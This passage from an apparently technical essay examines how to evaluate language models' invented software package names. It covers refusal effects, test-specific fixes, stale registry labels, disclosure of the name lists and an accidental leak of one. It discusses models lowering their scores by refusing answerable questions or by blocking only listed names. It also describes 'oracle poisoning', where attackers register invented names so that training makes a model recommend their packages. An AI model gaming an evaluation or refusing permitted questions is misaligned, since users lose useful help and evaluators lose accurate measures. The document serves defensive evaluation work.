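| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
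| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

Refusals explain only about half of GPT-5.4-mini's move from last place to first. When only answered questions count, it ranks third, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it names fewer packages per answer. It passes the other two only when refusals count as safe responses.

The loss formula uses the rate of false names per query, which is reasonable because a refused question exposes nobody. But a model that refused every question would have a loss of zero, and its users, still needing a package, might reword the question or ask another assistant. An evaluator should therefore publish the share of questions refused, along with the rate of false names per query, per answered query and per package mentioned.

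The evaluator should also report *L*(*k*) both per query and per answered query. If a developer makes a model refuse half of all questions at random, the per-query figure halves and the per-answered-query figure stays the same. A developer could lower both by making the model refuse the questions that used to produce false names. That does protect users from attackers, but it makes the model less useful, so the evaluator should also report how many questions the model answers correctly.

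Defences against false package names can also change the total number of packages named, which is the denominator of the false share. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested DoLa, a method that changes how a model chooses its next word. DoLa raised the false share of Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3%, but the models also named about a third fewer packages, so the number of false names may have fallen.

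The source of the questions can also reverse a ranking. On Churilov's two sets of Stack Overflow questions, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest false share of the five models, at 1.5% and 1.8%. On the two sets written by a language model, GPT-5.4-mini's false share was the highest or joint highest, at 5.4% and 6.3%. It may have refused the Stack Overflow questions it would have got wrong. An evaluator should decide the mix of questions before the test and publish the results for each source.

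### Fixes that cover only the test

A developer who knows which false names are on the evaluator's list can block them. This protects users from those names, but the model may invent others in their place. Suppose a model gives 1,000 false names per million queries, 600 of them from the list. Blocking the listed names cuts the total to 400 if the number of unlisted names stays the same. If unlisted names rise to 900, new names have replaced most of the blocked ones. The evaluator has to search for false names again after the fix to find out which has happened.

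Training can be just as narrow. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) developed adaptive unlearning, a method for reducing false package names. The model writes code and lists the packages the code needs, and a program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index. Training then makes the real names more likely and the false ones less likely. Once a question stops producing false names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the question and training continues.

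The rewording is meant to stop the model from memorising answers to particular questions, and it seems to help. With six rewordings per question, 3.9% of the packages named in the test were false. Without rewording, the figure was 12.7% in one part of the paper and 10.7% in another.

In the main results, the false share fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters. But the researchers trained the model on only 20 questions, and the 40 test questions were two rewordings of each. The result therefore shows that the fix works when the wording changes, but the researchers didn't test whether it carries over to other subjects.

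An evaluator can check whether an improvement extends beyond the published test by using private rewordings of its questions and private questions on new subjects. If the loss falls by 90% on the published questions and their rewordings but by only 20% on new subjects, most of the improvement is specific to the test.

Models can also memorise a test without anyone intending it. Churilov reused questions that had been public since January 2025, which made the results comparable with the 2024 study. Churilov acknowledges that the 2026 models may have trained on those questions, which would make their error rates too low. The study did not check for this by testing the models on new questions. Evaluators can keep an old set for comparisons over time, but they need a private set too.

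### Labels that go out of date

Outdated answer keys are a problem for factual benchmarks generally. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that they marked correct answers as wrong at a rate above 10% in more than half of its comparisons. The problem tended to be worse for newer models because their answers reflected more recent facts.

Package lists also go out of date. Churilov checked 2,464 supposedly false package names against the live registries, and 161 belonged to packages that had existed before a model named them. Scoring against an old list penalises a model for knowing about new packages.

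The solution is to date the labels. For each name, the evaluator should record when the model produced it, when the evaluator checked the registry, and when a package of that name first appeared. A label such as "registrable on 7 November" stays true even if someone registers the name the next day. The dates aren't always exact. For PyPI, Churilov used the date of the earliest file still visible, which is too late if the owner has deleted older files. If a package appeared while a model was still working through a batch of questions, Churilov marked the name as unknown.

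The evaluator also has to recheck the names. Outsiders registered 24 of the names that Churilov had not published, a median of 89 days after the end of April. The first registration came after 13 days and the last after 153. Monthly checks would have caught each one within weeks.

Registering a name can lower *L*(*k*) but never raise it, even when an attacker registers the name. The evaluator should therefore update the separate total for names held by strangers at the same time as *L*(*k*).

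Even a malware record doesn't prove that a criminal registered the name. OpenSourceMalware attributes 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025 to bug-bounty researchers, who look for security flaws for rewards. The label may soon change again, because npm publishes a placeholder under the name after it removes malware.

Unit 42 monitors new registrations of the domains on its watch list and investigates each one. If the new owner is harmless, such as a company protecting its brand, Unit 42 takes the domain off the list. An evaluator would do better to keep the domain and change its label, since the owner may let the registration lapse.

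Label changes can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models give the same false name equally often, but the evaluator tests one in January and the other in July. If a defender registers the name in March, the second model looks safer. The evaluator can avoid this by storing the first model's answers and relabelling them in July, so that both scores reflect the risk at that time. The original labels still show what each model got wrong when it was tested.

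### When an attacker corrupts the training signal

A changed label does more damage if developers train on it. Adaptive unlearning minimises a sum of three terms,

*T* = 1.00 *R* + 1.25 *F* + 1.00 *C*.

The registry lookup determines whether a name counts towards *R* or *F*. *R* falls as the model gives real package names a higher probability, and *F* falls as it gives false names a lower probability. *C* covers everything else the model writes and prevents training from damaging it.

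If an attacker registers a false name before the developer copies PyPI's index, the lookup succeeds, the name moves from *F* to *R*, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and point out that nothing in the training process would reveal it. In one of their examples, training raised the probability of two real packages from near zero to near certainty, and it could presumably do the same for a poisoned name.

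If the evaluator used the same copy of the index, the test would count the attacker's package as correct. The measured error rate could fall while the model became more dangerous. Any training method that rewards a name just because it exists has the same weakness.

Spracklen and colleagues say that developers should train on a copy of the registry audited for such registrations. Auditing all of PyPI's roughly 857,000 names would be a huge job, but a developer only has to check the names the model produces. Recently published packages with few users deserve the most attention, and the developer can leave doubtful names out of training.

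Using an index copied before the model's release is another partial defence, because attackers couldn't yet have seen that model's mistakes. But they could have found the same false names with an earlier model, and using an old index would also train the model to avoid newer, legitimate packages.

Churilov found that outsiders registered about 1% of false names in six months, which suggests that poisoning of the training by chance would be rare. A deliberate attacker would choose the names the model gives most often, so that average is weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

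### Publishing the names or withholding them

Publishing a list of registrable names saves attackers the work of finding them, but withholding it makes the results harder to check. The main studies have mostly published totals and restricted access to the names.

| Study | Private disclosure | Published | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral | Code, questions and total counts | Full list of false names, for verified researchers |
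| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, version 4 | PyPI and Socket | Code, analysis plan and total counts | Raw answers, for verified researchers |
| Unit 42 | Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies | Partly redacted domains | Full domains from one campaign, on request |

In the 2024 study, none of the four model companies had replied by the time the paper appeared. Evaluators should probably contact the registry first, because it can block a name for users of every model, while a model company can fix only its own models.

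Other researchers have been more open. Raj and Sahu print many of their false package names in full, including some that had no package on PyPI. Lanyado protected a false name by registering it with a harmless package before publicising it. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues decided against registering names because they thought it would mislead people, waste the registry's resources and possibly break its terms of service.

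Version 4 of Churilov's paper prints examples without helping attackers. Every false name in them is in an npm scope that already belongs to someone, so an outsider can't register it. But PyPI has no scopes, so the examples are all in JavaScript and aren't representative.

Withholding names makes mistakes harder for others to find. Socket could spot the Ember mistake because it had the list. Churilov later found that the stored data gave 139 universal names under the old method, not the 127 reported in the earlier versions. Readers who had only the totals could not have discovered this. Those versions also said that the raw answers were in a restricted archive, but Churilov had never deposited them there.

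Withholding registrable names has limited benefit, because an attacker can build a similar list for about $1,160, and Churilov detected no rise in registrations after publication. Still, most readers have no use for the names, and restricted access is enough for those who want to check the work. Evaluators should therefore withhold the names but let at least one independent group examine them.

They can also publish a single cryptographic hash of the whole list, a kind of fingerprint that lets anyone who later sees the list check that nobody has altered it. Publishing a separate hash for each name would be a mistake, because an attacker could hash likely names and look for matches.

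### Six months of accidental exposure

Churilov intended to keep the universal list private and sent it to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day, Churilov accidentally included it in the study's public code repository and in an open archive.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April | The list becomes public |
| 23 July | Churilov notices and tells Socket |
| 26 July | Someone else makes a public copy of the repository |
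| August | Churilov deletes the list from the current version, but it remains in the repository's history and the archive |
| 7 November | Churilov removes it from the history, restricts the archive and tells PyPI |

The copy from 26 July is still public, so deleting the current file isn't enough once a list has leaked. The copy's owner made it three days after Churilov noticed the mistake, so removing the list immediately might have prevented it. Evaluators should store such a list outside any folder they plan to publish, and have a program search every release for the names on it.

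Churilov had also printed some names in the paper on purpose. An outsider registered one of them 47 days after it appeared in version 2, but the package was empty. In September, Schipper repeated three of the printed names in a blog post and noted that two were still unregistered. Version 4 leaves out the printed names that outsiders could register, but those names are already public.

### Reporting unregistered names to npm

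Churilov could email the list to PyPI's security team but found no similar route at npm, whose security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. npm's support site redirected registry reports to a bug-bounty programme, which Churilov considered unsuitable for academic work. Socket reviewed the npm names instead.

npm's published rules show why such a report has nowhere obvious to go. To report malware, a user clicks a button on the package's page, but an unregistered name has no page. GitHub's *npm Registry*, which sets out the rules of the bounty programme, excludes malicious packages and refers people to support. It also describes package names as "intentionally public" and rejects reports that someone can collect them unless the reporter demonstrates a further impact. A list of names that don't exist yet fits neither category.

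Reports of active malware can also be lost if they are sent to the wrong place. According to the news site The Record, GitHub closed two reports sent to its bounty channel by the threat-intelligence group Deep Specter Research as ineligible while a worm was still spreading through software packages. The closures seem consistent with the programme's rules.

npm's security policy says that its support site is the best and fastest way to raise any security matter, and that staff will pass such reports to a security contact. An evaluator should try this first and keep a record of the attempt. If the report goes nowhere, a security company that already works with the registry is a sensible alternative. The evaluator should allow time for this before publishing, since Churilov's private window lasted only a day.

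### Errors that need no attacker

The most serious objection to an exploitability-weighted score is that it gives developers a reason to neglect ordinary errors. The loss formula assigns zero to any error an outsider can't claim, such as a wrong medical dose or an invented court ruling. False paths and subdomains, which made up most of Unit 42's dead addresses, normally add nothing to the score either, though they send people to pages that don't exist.

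Attempts to reduce false package names show that the conflict can occur. In the table, the code score for fine-tuning is the share of problems solved on one programming test, while the other code scores are averages over four tests.

| Method and model | False share of packages, before and after | Code score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek 6.7B | 16.1% to 2.7% | 51.4% to 25.3% |
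| Partial model collapse, DeepSeek 7B | 21.2% to 11.8% | 67.0% to 51.7% |
| Adaptive unlearning, DeepSeek 7B | 21.2% to 2.6% | 67.0% to 68.6% |
| Adaptive unlearning, DeepSeek 16B | 27.8% to 6.1% | 77.4% to 73.2% |
| Gradient ascent, DeepSeek 16B | 27.8% to 13.8% | 77.4% to 77.4% |

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the valid answers left from their main experiments after removing the false names. The model then gave far fewer false names but solved only half as many problems, so an evaluator who looked only at false names would have called the fine-tuning a great success.

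Choosing between the two 16B results is harder. Gradient ascent, which trains the model away from false names, removed about half of them without reducing the code score. Adaptive unlearning removed more but made the model somewhat worse at programming, so a developer needs both columns to decide which model to release.

The best reply to the objection is to report two scores. The first should measure the harm all the model's errors do to users when nobody attacks, including the ten minutes a programmer loses to a failed install. The second should measure the additional harm an attacker could cause. The evaluator shouldn't simply add them, because the second harm occurs only if someone attacks.

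Two scores solve the measurement problem, but developers may still concentrate on whichever one customers notice. A release rule can reduce this by requiring that *L*(*k*) be below a stated limit and that the ordinary cost of errors be no higher than in the previous version. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model would probably fail the second condition.

Dropping the exploitability score would also mean judging developers only on the ordinary error rate. They would then have little reason to fix one rare false name, even if the model gives it every time someone asks a particular question.
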